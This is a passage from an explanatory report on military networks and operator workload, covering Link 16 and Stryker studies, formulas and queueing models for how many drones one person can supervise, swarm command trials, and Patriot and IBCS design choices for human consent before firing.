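A pilot on voice radio also has to turn each spoken report into a position and direction, remember it, and project it forward while listening to the next one. With Link 16, the pilot looks at a display, and the software does most of the work of reconciling reports and passing them on, which occupied the platoon sergeant in the ground study.

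Pilots told RAND that they used the time they saved to fit in more engagements before running low on fuel. It also meant that a wingman, who would otherwise spend most of his effort watching for threats, could attack as well. Pilots could also approach from a better position before their own radar had found the target, or chase an enemy towards colleagues waiting with their radars off.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the result. RAND formally interviewed two pilots and discussed the findings with four more. Nobody had measured the pilots' awareness or decisions during the flights. The analysts scored the quality of the information in each condition, but Link 16 was bound to do well under their rule, which gave full marks to a position less than a second old and a quarter of the marks to one between one and ten seconds old. The Office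 of Force Transformation, a leading advocate of networks, commissioned the study, although only after the trials were over.

The kill ratios themselves are harder to dismiss. The sample was large, the effect was about the same by day and night, and the two groups flew the same type of aircraft. However, the losses were simulated, and the opponents had no data link.

### Stryker brigades

A companion RAND study, also from 2005, compared a Stryker brigade's mock attack on a town with the usual results of light infantry brigades at the same training centre. A Stryker brigade is an Army unit of wheeled armoured vehicles with extensive digital communications. Light infantry lost about ten soldiers for each enemy casualty, and the Stryker brigade lost about one.

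That is a larger improvement than Link 16 produced, but harder to credit to the network, because the Stryker brigade also had armoured vehicles and more reconnaissance troops, either of which could reduce casualties. The warning about poorly trained users that Hawley cited comes from the same study.

The equipment was then used in Iraq. Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005) described a leaked assessment of the first Stryker brigade there by the Center for Army Lessons Learned. The center's analysts reported that the command systems in the brigade's vehicles overheated and had problems with speed, interoperability and maintenance. A system that slows down or overheats will deliver less of the benefit seen in the mock attack, though these problems don't contradict that result.

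RAND (2007) later compared two Stryker brigades with the 101st Airborne Division, which had only limited digital communications. All three had operated in the same part of northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005. Real operations are a better guide to war than an exercise, but the units served there at different times, and the insurgency changed a great deal in those two years. Differences between the units may therefore be due as much to the enemy as to the network.

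### Who should have the display

Armies also have to decide how far down the chain of command to extend a network. Smith (2011), in *Nett Warrior C3Conflict Experiment*, studied this question for Nett Warrior, a wireless system that shows an infantry leader the positions of other leaders on a digital map. Soldiers at Fort Benning played a computer war game in groups of three, each with a squad leader and two team leaders under him. In the "full" condition, all three had the display. In the "partial" condition, only the squad leader had it, and the team leaders saw only what was in their line of sight.

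The game recorded where the players moved, what commands they gave and what they typed to each other over 30 missions. Smith tested 18 predictions that squads would do better in the full condition, for example by stopping less often to huddle round the leader, taking up positions faster and keeping closer to his route. The data confirmed ten, and no measure favoured the partial condition. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would confirm about one of the 18.

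This is fairly good evidence that wider sharing helped a small team move together. It doesn't show that the network reduced anyone's burden. Smith argued that squad leaders would probably have less work if their team leaders had the display too, but the experiment did not measure workload. The players sat at computers, whereas a real team leader would be reading the display while carrying a rifle through a wood. Smith acknowledged that the game distorted distances. The experiment also had no group that used only paper maps and radio.

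### Email in a large headquarters

The most direct challenge to the network-centric claim came from a two-week exercise run from Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. A division headquarters and two brigade headquarters, one American and one British, dealt with simulated events such as roadside bombs and demonstrations. The 213 staff in the full organisation sent 19,168 emails.

Twice a day, staff in the three headquarters received an on-screen quiz of about eight questions on what was happening in their area. In an analysis published in 2016, researchers compared the scores with the pattern of emails among 89 people. For the first week, they found no relationship between a person's score and how many people that person sent email to or received it from. In the second week, people with higher scores tended to receive email from more colleagues and send it to fewer.

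This has several possible explanations. Writing to many people may take attention away from the wider situation. People who already know little may write to more colleagues to ask for help, and those who know a lot may attract questions. The researchers did not have the content of the emails, so they could not tell requests from reports.

The quiz may also have exaggerated the effect. Unanswered questions counted as wrong, and an officer in the middle of a busy exchange is more likely to leave a question blank. Everyone in a headquarters got the same questions whatever their job, so a supply officer who knew where the fuel was could still score badly on questions about civilian protests. The analysis also left out telephone calls.

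The finding is still hard to reconcile with the claim that sharing more information improves awareness, since nobody lacked information to share. The load was also uneven, with about 31 per cent of the staff accounting for 80 per cent of the outgoing email connections. Although the network could have connected everyone, by the second week people with similar scores were more likely to write to each other, so the poorly informed wrote largely to one another.

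### Why the results differ

These results can all be true because the studies measured different things. F-15 pilots won more fights, infantry leaders in a game coordinated better, scouts reported accurately but late, and some staff officers who wrote to many people knew less. The more useful question is what the helpful networks had in common.

How a network changes the work of sharing information depends partly on the task. Every F-15 pilot needs to know the position, speed and identity of nearby aircraft, and a computer can express all of that in a short standard message. But a headquarters has to work out what the enemy intends and what to do about it, which no standard message can fully convey. The form of the information also matters. The Link 16 data link sends tracks quickly but is less suited to pictures. In a test using a Baghdad scenario, aircrew and a ground controller agreed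 on what they were looking at about seven minutes sooner, on average, with a faster data link than with Link 16.

Networks also differ in how far people can rely on their data. The war game always had each player's location. In the 2009 field study, hills and distance could interrupt the soldiers' network. The soldiers could not tell an ordinary dropout from an attack that cut the connection intermittently, so they had to judge the network as well as the enemy. The crew of Gettysburg were worse off, because they did not know how unreliable their identification systems had become.

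How a network changes a person's work probably depends most on their role in the flow of information. Link 16 sends one aircraft's track to the others without a person relaying it, and a team leader with a Nett Warrior display doesn't have to ask the squad leader where to go. But the platoon sergeant in the field study relayed information himself, and perhaps the staff officers who wrote to many people did too. For people in that role, each new source or recipient can mean more to read, compare and retype.

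Differences in training explain only part of these results. The F-15 pilots were practised at their job, while the Fort Knox commanders were in new teams with unfamiliar equipment, which fits the idea that networks help skilled users more. But the soldiers in the 2009 study had only eight days of training and field trials, and their reports were accurate. Better training might have saved them some typing time, but it would not have repaired a faulty device or sped up the network. A good test, which none of these studies fully carried out, would give the same trained teams similar missions with and without the network and record the outcome, the accuracy of their understanding and the time spent on messages.

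### Lindsay's argument and the proponents' reply

In *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that the extra work is a normal result of information technology, not just a sign of poor equipment. People in digitised armed forces, he writes, struggle with their own information systems as well as with the enemy. Commanders adopt a system to reduce uncertainty, but units then have to agree on formats, access and who keeps the data current. When they fail to agree, or when the situation changes, new errors and delays appear. Users then add another tool or procedure, which somebody also has to coordinate.

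Some of the systems Lindsay studied succeeded despite the extra work. One was the Royal Air Force's air defence system in the Battle of Britain, in which radar stations, observers and control rooms followed well-rehearsed procedures. The problem was difficult but fairly stable, since bombers had to cross the Channel and controllers had to direct fighters to meet them. He expected more trouble where a rigid system meets a problem that keeps changing, and one of his examples was a special operations unit in Iraq in which he had served. His detailed case studies show how the extra work arises, but they can't show how often it outweighs the benefit.

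Garstka's view of the 2003 invasion works as a reply to Lindsay, though he did not intend it as one. He argued that the ability to share information had improved ten- to a hundredfold, and that "it didn't need to be a perfect network". A force may accept a lot of extra typing if it knows where its own units are. The Link 16 trials support him, because the F-15s did far better with the link than without it, whatever work it created.

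But his reply is about the whole force, while Lindsay's argument is partly about the people inside it. Both could be right about the same network if fighting units gain from a clearer picture while a few staff officers work much harder to maintain it. A commander who looks only at the overall result may not notice that these officers are overloaded until one of them misses a report.

Proponents could also argue that the extra work will shrink as people learn. The evidence is short-term and mixed. At Fort Knox, the higher commanders' ratings of frustration, mental demand and time pressure generally fell during the experiment, from 50–60 per cent of the maximum to 40–50 per cent, but their agreement about the main threats did not improve. At Fort Leavenworth, the association between writing to many people and knowing less appeared only in the second week. Two weeks is not long, though, and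 a staff that had worked together for a year might have learned whom to leave off an email.

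## How many automated systems one person can supervise

One person can supervise several automated machines because each can work alone for a while, though one may need help while the operator is busy with another. In practice, one person often still supervises only one machine. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, notes that US civil rules forbid one person to fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. Uncrewed military aircraft have likewise needed at least one operator each. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to change this with its CODE programme, which by 2019 had shown one mission commander supervising several cooperating aircraft, even in trials without GPS or working communications.

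How many machines one person can manage depends on how often they need help, how long it takes to help them, and whether several need it at the same time.

### From neglect time to a number

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) defines it as ending when the machine's error passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the job, since a drone photographing a wall can safely drift further than one flying near an airliner. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with one machine, including working out what state it is in. Waiting time is how long a machine that needs attention goes without it.

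The basic estimate of how many machines one person can supervise is:

capacity = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

If each machine can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can supervise 10 / 1 + 1 = 11 machines. While the first machine works alone, the operator can attend to the other ten for a minute each, then return to the first just as it needs help again.

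This is an upper limit, because the operator never pauses and every machine has to need help at exactly the right moment. In 2008 Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the denominator:

capacity = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If machines wait 1.5 minutes on average, the capacity falls to 10 / 2.5 + 1 = 5 machines. In their waiting time, Cummings and Mitchell counted the time a machine spends in a queue, the time the operator takes to switch attention to it, and the time before the operator notices that it needs help.

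The second formula is more realistic but harder to use, because waiting time depends on fleet size. A planner who measures waits of 1.5 minutes with 11 machines will calculate a capacity of five machines. But five machines would probably produce shorter waits, and putting those into the formula would give a higher capacity.

### Why a busy operator builds up a queue

In practice, requests for the operator's attention come at irregular intervals. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes a model by Donmez and colleagues that treats the operator as a single server working through a queue of tasks.

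The simplest such model is the M/M/1 queue, in which one server handles requests that arrive at random and take randomly varying times. If an operator gets 0.8 requests a minute and needs an average of one minute for each, the operator is busy 80 per cent of the time. The average wait before the operator starts on a request is 0.8 × 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 minutes, and about 11 per cent of requests wait longer than 10 minutes. Waits are long because requests sometimes arrive close together, and the operator cannot use earlier quiet minutes to get ahead on them. If the operator were busy 50 per cent of the time, the average wait would be one minute, and at 90 per cent it would be nine.

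The M/M/1 model is only approximate for a small fleet. It assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many are already waiting, but a drone already in the queue cannot join it again. If each drone in a fleet of eight works alone for an average of 10 minutes, a version of the model for fleets of fixed size gives an average wait of about 1.1 minutes, with the operator busy 66 per cent of the time. With 11 drones, the wait is about 2.1 minutes, and each drone spends 76 per cent of its time working, compared with 91 per cent under the perfect timetable assumed in the basic estimate.

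Both versions are also too optimistic in assuming that a busy operator works as quickly as a rested one. Hussein and Abbass cite research linking constant task switching with slower responses and more errors. When an operator has little time to spare, even a small delay can make waits much longer. In the M/M/1 example, an extra 7.5 seconds per request would raise utilisation from 80 to 90 per cent and the average wait from 4 minutes to about 10.

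### Requests that arrive together

These models also assume that the machines need help independently of one another. If eight machines each send a request every 10 minutes on average, the chance that all eight do so in a given minute is about 1 in 150 million. But if they share a data link, a single failure can make all eight send a request at once.

If eight machines need help at the same moment and each takes the operator one minute, the first gets help immediately and the last waits 7 minutes. If nothing else happens in that hour, the operator is busy for 8 of the 60 minutes, or 13 per cent of the time. Someone who looked only at this average might well give the operator more machines.

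Machines on a network may need the operator's help at the same time because they rely on the same satellite signals, run the same faulty software or fly into the same storm. They can also get in each other's way, or need new orders when one fails and leaves a gap. The failure that causes their requests for help may also cut off the information the operator needs to answer them.

Waymo's robotaxis provided a civil example during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, and the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion. A commentary from Stanford Law School's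 Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. A remote helper might therefore have to free one vehicle before another could move, which is hard if the system handles each request separately.

Cummings and colleagues noted that military operations often consist of long quiet periods followed by short bursts of urgent decisions. An enemy who jams a military network is trying to cause such a burst. Cummings and colleagues put the time for a veto in Patriot's automatic mode at about 15 seconds. If eight engagements begin together and checking each one takes 10 seconds, the operator can finish only one check in time. The operator's average workload for the day could still be very low.

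### Experiments with several vehicles

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used a capacity estimate to choose the fleet sizes for an experiment. Six experienced drone pilots wore a headset that showed a miniature city with simulated drones inspecting its buildings. The drones flew themselves, but the pilots had to relaunch them after charging, reroute them and steer them by hand when they lost GPS or came too close to something. Each run lasted seven minutes.

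From earlier trials, the researchers estimated that each drone would need attention every 263 seconds and that each interaction would take 24.8 seconds. This gave a capacity of 263 / 24.8 = 10.6 drones. They did not add one to this ratio because the 263 seconds, measured from one request to the next, already included the interaction. The pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers stopped the simulation three times in each run to ask the pilots what was happening, and scored their answers from 0 to 1.

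| Drones | Share of the pilot's time the estimate implies | Awareness of drone status | Awareness of mission progress | Workload, out of 10 | Inspection points covered per drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 0.86 | 0.76 | 4.17 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.63 | 0.71 | 5.83 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 142% | 0.61 | 0.70 | 6.33 | 32.1 |

With 10 drones, the pilots were just within their estimated capacity and covered almost as many points per drone as with five, but they knew much less about which drones had stopped and why. A supervisor who judged the pilots only by points covered would probably have missed this. By the same estimate, 15 drones were more work than a pilot could do, and some pilots coped by leaving the drones alone unless something went wrong. One pilot said that five would be comfortable and 10 would be "pushing it", and that he would fly 15 only in a simulator.

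The fall in output at 15 drones is less informative than it looks because the buildings had only 532 inspection points, so 15 drones could average at most 35.5 each. Only six pilots took part, and their scores varied a lot, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues called 10.6 an upper bound and treated 5 to 10 drones as the practical range. They expected real communication delays and higher stakes to reduce the number of drones a pilot could supervise. Their calculation also used average rates of GPS trouble, but a jammer could affect every drone at once.

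The number of machines an operator supervises may also change during a mission, for example when one operator takes over another's. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested the effect of such changes on 34 people in two online studies (*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, 2026). Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and they had to name its colour and rate their workload.

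Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy was lower after an increase of eight than when the number stayed the same, and higher after a decrease of eight. After a small reduction, people tended to rate their workload at least as high as when the number had not changed, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over. Hunt and colleagues acknowledged that the task was artificial, because software can usually report a missing drone and the participants gave no orders. The results still suggest that an operator who can manage 16 drones may do worse just after moving up from eight.

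The method of control also matters. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) reports a study of people who used three methods of control to help automated vehicles past road works remotely. As the number of requests increased, so did the average time each one went unattended. At every level of requests, vehicles waited longest when operators guided their trajectory and least when operators planned a path for them. One person may therefore be able to supervise more vehicles with some controls than with others.

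In an older military experiment described by Cummings and colleagues, participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles in a simulated future control system. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two. Studies of air traffic control found a similar drop beyond 16 aircraft.

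The figure of 16 comes from missiles that needed only high-level orders, so it should not be taken as a general human limit. Pilots in the 2026 study sometimes had to fly a drone by hand, and their awareness had already fallen at 10 drones. Hunt and colleagues also thought it impractical to set one number for all swarms, because the limit varies with the task, the controls and the behaviour of the machines.

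### Commanding a swarm as one unit

Some designers hope to avoid the limit by having the operator command the group as a whole. An order such as "search that building" takes about as long to give to 50 drones as to five, if software decides which drone goes where. The goal, which researchers call scale invariance, is for one person to manage a swarm of any size effectively.

Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues express the time a person needs to manage several machines as f(N) × interaction time, where N is the number of machines. In the simplest case f(N) = N, so twice as many machines take twice as long. If a swarm behaves as one unit, f(N) stays the same as N grows.

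AI agents may make group commands easier to give. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes agents that turn a single instruction into a mission for several drones. It reports 255 simulated missions and a separate comparison that varied the number of drones from one to five. Neither involved human participants, and the paper describes the benefits for operators as hypotheses for a later study.

The results from the pilots inspecting buildings give some support to scale invariance. As the fleet grew, their awareness of the whole mission fell only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.70, and they became better at identifying which buildings had drones working on them. Their awareness of individual drones fell much further. A display of the whole group may therefore be enough to follow the group's progress, but not to spot which drone is in trouble.

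*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" and reports the best field evidence, from a DARPA exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two commanders took turns running a swarm of small drones and ground robots in a mock town. Each wore a virtual reality headset and gave orders, such as to survey the outside of a building, and the software could choose suitable vehicles. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. It classified 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3 per cent, as overload.

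Workload was much higher than average for about half an hour on 16 November, when the team tried to launch all 91 of its real vehicles at once in front of invited visitors. A plan with only eight group orders started the mission, and 74 vehicles moved out in the first 35 minutes. During that time, 70 of 432 workload estimates (16 per cent) were in the overload range, compared with under 5 per cent for the rest of the shift.

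Much of the extra work involved vehicles that had not performed as planned. Some blocked each other near the launch area, and the commander gave new orders to free them instead of waiting for the software to do so. Estimated workload peaked while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked and whether returning ones had finished their tasks or been put out of action. The longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries.

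On the same commander's shift the next day, strong winds and trouble with the shared mobile network delayed the launch. Each time the network restarted, the team also had to restart every vehicle. Although no vehicles were deployed early in the shift, the commander's workload over the whole shift averaged 50.3 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50.5 the day before. Workload evidently did not depend only on how many vehicles were moving.

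Adams and colleagues had good reason to answer "yes", since the commanders completed their missions and were overloaded only briefly. But both commanders had been on the project since 2017, and other team members helped by changing batteries, watching for safety problems and running the computer that passed orders to the vehicles. The recorded estimates showed no overload in the shift with the most vehicles, about 200 including simulated ones, but the two commanders were sharing the work.

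The workload figures also leave out any sudden peaks in what the swarm commander had to look at, which might be when the strain was greatest. The team's eye tracker did not fit with the headset, so the researchers used an average from a model for visual workload. The figures may be too high for the time when the visitors were there, because stress can raise heart rate and breathing.

Together, the studies suggest that the time needed to deal with exceptions grows with the swarm, even when the time needed to give orders stays nearly constant. Suppose that in any minute 2 per cent of the vehicles need individual attention for 30 seconds each. This would take up 20 per cent of the commander's time with 20 vehicles and all of it with 100, leaving none for group orders. The number of blockages could grow even faster, since 20 vehicles make 190 pairs that might get in each other's way and 100 make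 4,950.

If better software resolved nine out of ten exceptions without help, 100 vehicles would again take up only 10 per cent of the commander's time. But if a shared link failed and every vehicle needed 30 seconds of individual attention, the last would wait 49.5 minutes, unless one group order could restart them all.

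## Designs meant to reduce what reaches the operator

A swarm commander would have far less to do if blocked vehicles could free themselves. Designers of military networks have tried to reduce operators' work by changing how crews consent to a launch, connecting separate systems, redesigning screens and using software to sort messages. Each change can also add work, because someone has to learn the new control, monitor the new link or check the new filter.

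### Consent before firing

The most direct way to help a crew supervise an automated engagement is to let them control parts of it. Hawley called the chances to do so "decision leverage points", and Patriot's automatic mode gave crews few of them. With more, a crew could, for example, tell the software to engage any missile that two radars had tracked, but to wait for permission if only one had. The software would handle the clearer cases, and the crew could use their few seconds on the doubtful ones.

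After the shoot-downs of 2003, the Army added a simpler control called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby. Under Weapon Safe, according to Armed Forces Journal, operators have to consent explicitly before the system engages a track, so firing becomes a separate decision from getting ready to fire.

If Weapon Safe had been on when the F/A-18 was lost, the tactical director's order would probably not have launched anything. But the false track would still have been on the screen, and someone would have had to decide whether to consent to a launch. The control gives crews a chance to use their judgement but no new evidence. Hawley, who wrote the article, reported no separate test of it. He said his team was mildly surprised by how much extra training such design changes required, because each one altered how crews used the system.

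Consent also takes time. Suppose 20 tracks labelled as missiles appear at once, but one is a friendly jet. The crew have 40 seconds and need 10 to judge each track, so they can judge four. If the system fires only with consent, 15 or 16 of the 19 missiles get through without being fired at. If it fires unless the crew stop it, there is an 80 per cent chance that they never judge the jet's track and the system fires at the jet. When a crew run out of time, the choice between consent and veto determines which mistake they make. When there is only one track to judge, waiting for consent adds little delay.

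Hawley made a similar point about saturation attacks, in which an enemy fires large numbers of ballistic missiles together. He wrote that such an attack clearly requires near-autonomous operation, where people monitor the system loosely but can still overrule it. Operators who trust the automation too little and supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed. To protect against both dangers, an army needs a control that crews can turn on and off, which gives them another mode to remember.

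The person whose consent is required can also be too far from the crew. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from Air Force controllers. Hawley thought this was often impractical against ballistic missiles, because there was too little time to ask, and that it effectively removed Patriot from combat. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, so it made no more mistakes, but it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came. The restrictions were still in force in 2017.

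Rules about human control do not determine how much control a crew has. Air and missile defence systems like Patriot have long been required to have "positive human control". Hawley complained that nobody had clearly defined the term and that in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console. A consent button would satisfy such a rule even if the crew pressed it every time.

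### Patriot's Fire Coordination Center

Crews could still see little under Weapon Safe. Traditionally, two people in a van ran each battery's engagements, an arrangement the Army came to regard as "no longer viable". It therefore added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post in the software package it tested in 2006 and 2007. The center resembled the combat information center of a US Navy Aegis cruiser, where a larger team assembles the air picture and advises on firing.

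The centre was meant to reduce the burden of judging faults. A larger team can divide the work, so that one person compares tracks from different batteries while another asks the Air Force about a missing aircraft. Hawley wrote that the Army would have to show that the centre added enough situation awareness to make firing decisions more accurate, and that it did so in time.

The two requirements conflict. Hawley put the time for the decision to engage the Tornado at less than 10 seconds. If a battery needed five seconds to raise a doubt with the centre and hear the answer, the centre's staff would have less than five seconds to look into it. They could save time by watching the same tracks from the start, but they would then need an accurate picture of every battery's sector, which somebody would have to maintain.

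The crews were so poorly prepared that the test could not show whether the centre met either requirement. The friendly-fire engagements during the test also cannot show whether the centre made things better or worse, because they reflect the software, crews and command arrangements together.

The USS Vincennes case makes the naval comparison less reassuring too. The ship was an Aegis cruiser, and many people in its combat information center had access to the correct altitude of the Iranian airliner it shot down. A larger team can catch a mistake, but its members can also repeat it to one another until they accept it as fact. Adding people helps most when they look at different evidence and can object quickly.

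### The Integrated Battle Command System

The Army has since tried to solve the problem at a larger scale with the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects radars, launchers and command posts through one network. *IBCS at the Crossroads* (Laird, 2026) described the older arrangement, in which Patriot, the longer-range THAAD missile defence system and the short-range units each had their own radar picture, fire-control logic and command post. Tactical Defense Media described IBCS as the intended replacement for the separate command nodes of Patriot, THAAD and higher air defence headquarters.

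If the design works, a battery whose radar is blocked by a hill can engage a target using another radar's track. Software combines the radars' reports, so crews spend less time working out whether two symbols represent the same aircraft. They may also have fewer kinds of console to learn. However, crews must now keep track of the state of a larger network. Even when their own radar is working well, they may have to consider whether a distant radar is out of alignment, or whether several confirmations of a track all came from the same sensor.

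The published test record gives little evidence of whether crews can manage this. Software faults in a 2016 user test helped delay the programme by several years. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, the Army completed the initial operational test in October 2022, and the results informed a full-rate production decision in April 2023. But DOT&E put its evaluation in a classified report. A year later, DOT&E's article of the same title left that evaluation unchanged, noted that the Army still had to demonstrate its fixes for known deficiencies, and recommended better simulation tools.

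A follow-on operational test ended with a missile flight test at White Sands, New Mexico, on 2 October 2025. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025), an Army account, calls the flight test a success in a contested environment. *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* (Sherman, 2025), which draws on the Army's statements, reports that the soldiers intercepted two manoeuvring cruise missiles. This is good evidence that the network can carry an engagement from detection to interception, but weaker evidence of reliability, because a system that hit only half its targets would hit two in a row a quarter of the time. The interceptions are also little evidence of how hard the crew had to work, or of whether they would have recognised a false track.

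The Army also wants IBCS to control equipment still in development. It plans to connect a new radar, LTAMDS, which DOT&E said would support a common view of the battlespace. It also plans to add a short-range air defence system whose platoons will have four launchers, a radar and an IBCS command post. DOT&E wrote that the Army needed to test the short-range system further before anyone could fully describe its effectiveness.

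The hardest test is to put many of these systems on the network together. DOT&E had expected the Army's 2026 campaign to be the first chance to show several new sensors and launchers, including the Sentinel A4 radar, on one network. That plan had changed for the Sentinel by the time of DOT&E's newest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report*. The Army tested the radar by itself at White Sands from February to April 2025. DOT&E observed that the test included neither realistic network configurations nor the systems meant to use the radar's data to start an engagement. Without these, the test could miss misread labels and duplicate tracks that a crew would then first encounter in the field.

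### Engineering the whole network

IBCS is one programme under one army, but most networks cross more organisational boundaries. The usual advice for them is system-of-systems engineering, which the Pentagon's 2008 *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* set out for networks whose parts keep separate owners. Someone takes responsibility for the whole network, and their engineers turn the capability commanders want into requirements, learn how each constituent system works and what its owner plans, and maintain an overall design. The engineers also watch for changes that could affect the network, coordinate upgrades, and check how well the result performs.

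Kaplan (2006) had explained two years earlier, in *A New Conceptual Framework for Net-Centric, Enterprise-Wide, System-of-Systems Engineering*, why this does not happen by itself. Developers do not know what they have in common with other programmes. Finding out takes so much effort that they eventually give up and go in different directions, so their systems do not work together properly. He proposed giving each system of systems an authority and an engineer, with shared test environments and much greater openness about each programme's plans.

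Managed interfaces are the most familiar part of the method. Connecting 12 systems takes up to 66 links if each pair needs its own translation, but only 12 if all the systems use one common standard. The operator benefits when, for example, a map overlay moves between screens automatically instead of having to be redrawn. Besides sharing a format, the systems' owners must also agree on what the data mean.

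Coordinated upgrades can reduce the work of testing even more. Suppose each of the 12 systems is moving from an old version to a new one. If the owners upgrade in any order, the network can pass through any of 2^12 = 4,096 combinations of versions. If they agree on a fixed order, there are only 13, counting the starting point, and testers can try every one. Crews also know in advance which system will change next. The drawback is that everyone behind a late programme has to wait. Kaplan recognised this trade-off between letting each system develop quickly and making the whole work together.

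Modular standards are meant to make parts of a system easier to replace. If a radar's processor connects to the rest of the radar through a published interface, a new supplier can replace the processor without changing the other parts. US law requires major weapon programmes to use this approach as far as practicable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in January 2025 that 14 of the 20 programmes it reviewed were doing so to at least some extent. Those programmes had not formally analysed the costs and benefits, so it is hard to say how much they gained. Modules that are easy to replace may also change more often, which would give operators more versions to keep up with.

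GAO's April 2025 review of joint command and control is a better guide to practice across the whole department. It examined Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the armed services and with allies. The department had begun to deliver some capability, but GAO found that it had no overall framework to guide the services' investments or measure their progress towards the shared goal. It also lacked a proper way to share lessons from its many experiments, and restrictions on classified information made it harder to exchange data.

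The 2008 guide was written to close much the same gaps. The review did not measure operators' work, so it cannot show that the missing framework overloaded anyone, but the command posts in the Network Integration Evaluations suggest how it could. A draft Army concept from 2014, quoted by Hawley and Swehla, blamed unsynchronised programmes for complexity that "cannot be overcome by the unit's organization, people, or available training resources".

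The method has limits even when people follow it. The 2008 guide drew on the experience of engineers working on existing programmes, not on a comparison of networks built with and without its advice. A manager who has to negotiate with owners may also get a good design but little change in the equipment. The programme office for the Air and Space Operations Center was in that position.

### Screens that show what the crew need

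Better interfaces can help even where the systems behind them remain awkward. Hawley and Swehla followed the design writer Donald Norman, who argued that designers have to make complexity manageable and users have to take the time to learn their tools. They recommended making individual systems easier to use, connecting them better and giving staffs more training as teams. They also recommended assessing the command post as a whole, because usability tests tend to check whether engineers built a system correctly and seldom whether they built the right one.

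Hawley and Swehla wanted displays to support what they called cognitive fusion, the ability of an experienced person to grasp a situation at a glance. A general who could do this with a paper map needed to see the enemy, his own units and the ground in one place. When the same facts are spread over several screens, the viewer has to combine them from memory. The psychologist Gary Klein, whom the study cites, warned that badly structured information technology can even prevent skilled commanders from using their expertise.

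The study also favoured giving different systems similar controls. A soldier who learns one menu then knows most of the next, and is less likely to confuse one system's buttons with another's. The similarity may cause trouble, though, if two systems behave differently in one rare mode. The study did not test redesigned command posts against the existing ones, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

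Air defence crews need to see how old and how uncertain a track is. A display could fade a symbol as its data aged, or draw a circle round it to show how far the aircraft might have gone. For an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second, the circle's radius would grow by a kilometre every four seconds. After 20 seconds without new data, the circle would be 10 kilometres wide, and the crew would know not to treat the position as exact.

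A study that Finger and Bisantz reported in 2002 gives this idea some support. Participants had to decide whether radar contacts were friendly or hostile. Some saw only symbols that became more degraded as the identification became less certain. They did as well as participants who also saw numerical probabilities, and better on some measures.

An experiment that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands published in 2009 comes closer to the problem on USS Gettysburg. Twenty-four people did a simulated task with an identification aid that returned "unknown" whenever a target had no working transponder. Half of them were told how reliable the aid was, and they adjusted their reliance on it more appropriately than the others did. A laboratory task is very different from work on a ship at night, but the finding supports showing how well the identification equipment is working next to the result it gives.

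Such displays add things to read, and 50 growing circles could hide the one that matters. They also depend on data that the network may not carry. If a radar's messages leave out the time of the last real detection, the receiving system cannot display it, so improving the display may first require changing the interface standard. Displaying the software's uncertainty also does not help when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result.

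### Automation that responds to workload

Adaptive automation changes the amount of help the operator gets rather than the display. It takes over more of a task when the operator is busy and gives it back when things are quiet. It is meant to reduce the burden of supervision, especially the short bursts of work that don't show up in averages. The trigger may be the number of tracks, the operator's performance, or physical signs such as heart rate and breathing, which researchers measured in the swarm commanders at Fort Campbell.

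In a 2009 study by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser, participants supervised several uncrewed vehicles while watching a map for changes. In one condition, software began helping to identify targets when a participant missed too many changes. Participants noticed more changes, had better situation awareness and reported less workload with this adaptive help than with none. They also did better than when the help came on regardless of their performance, which suggests that the timing of automation matters as well as the amount.

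Adapting automation to workload would be harder in air defence. A workload estimate that arrives every five seconds, like the one at Fort Campbell, might reveal an overload only after half the time for a 10-second decision had passed. The operator also has to know which tasks the software has just taken over. If automation took control of firing whenever workload rose, a crew would lose the right to consent just when the picture was most confused. It seems safer to let software adapt the supporting work, for example by sorting messages or postponing routine reports, and to leave changes of firing mode to a deliberate human decision.

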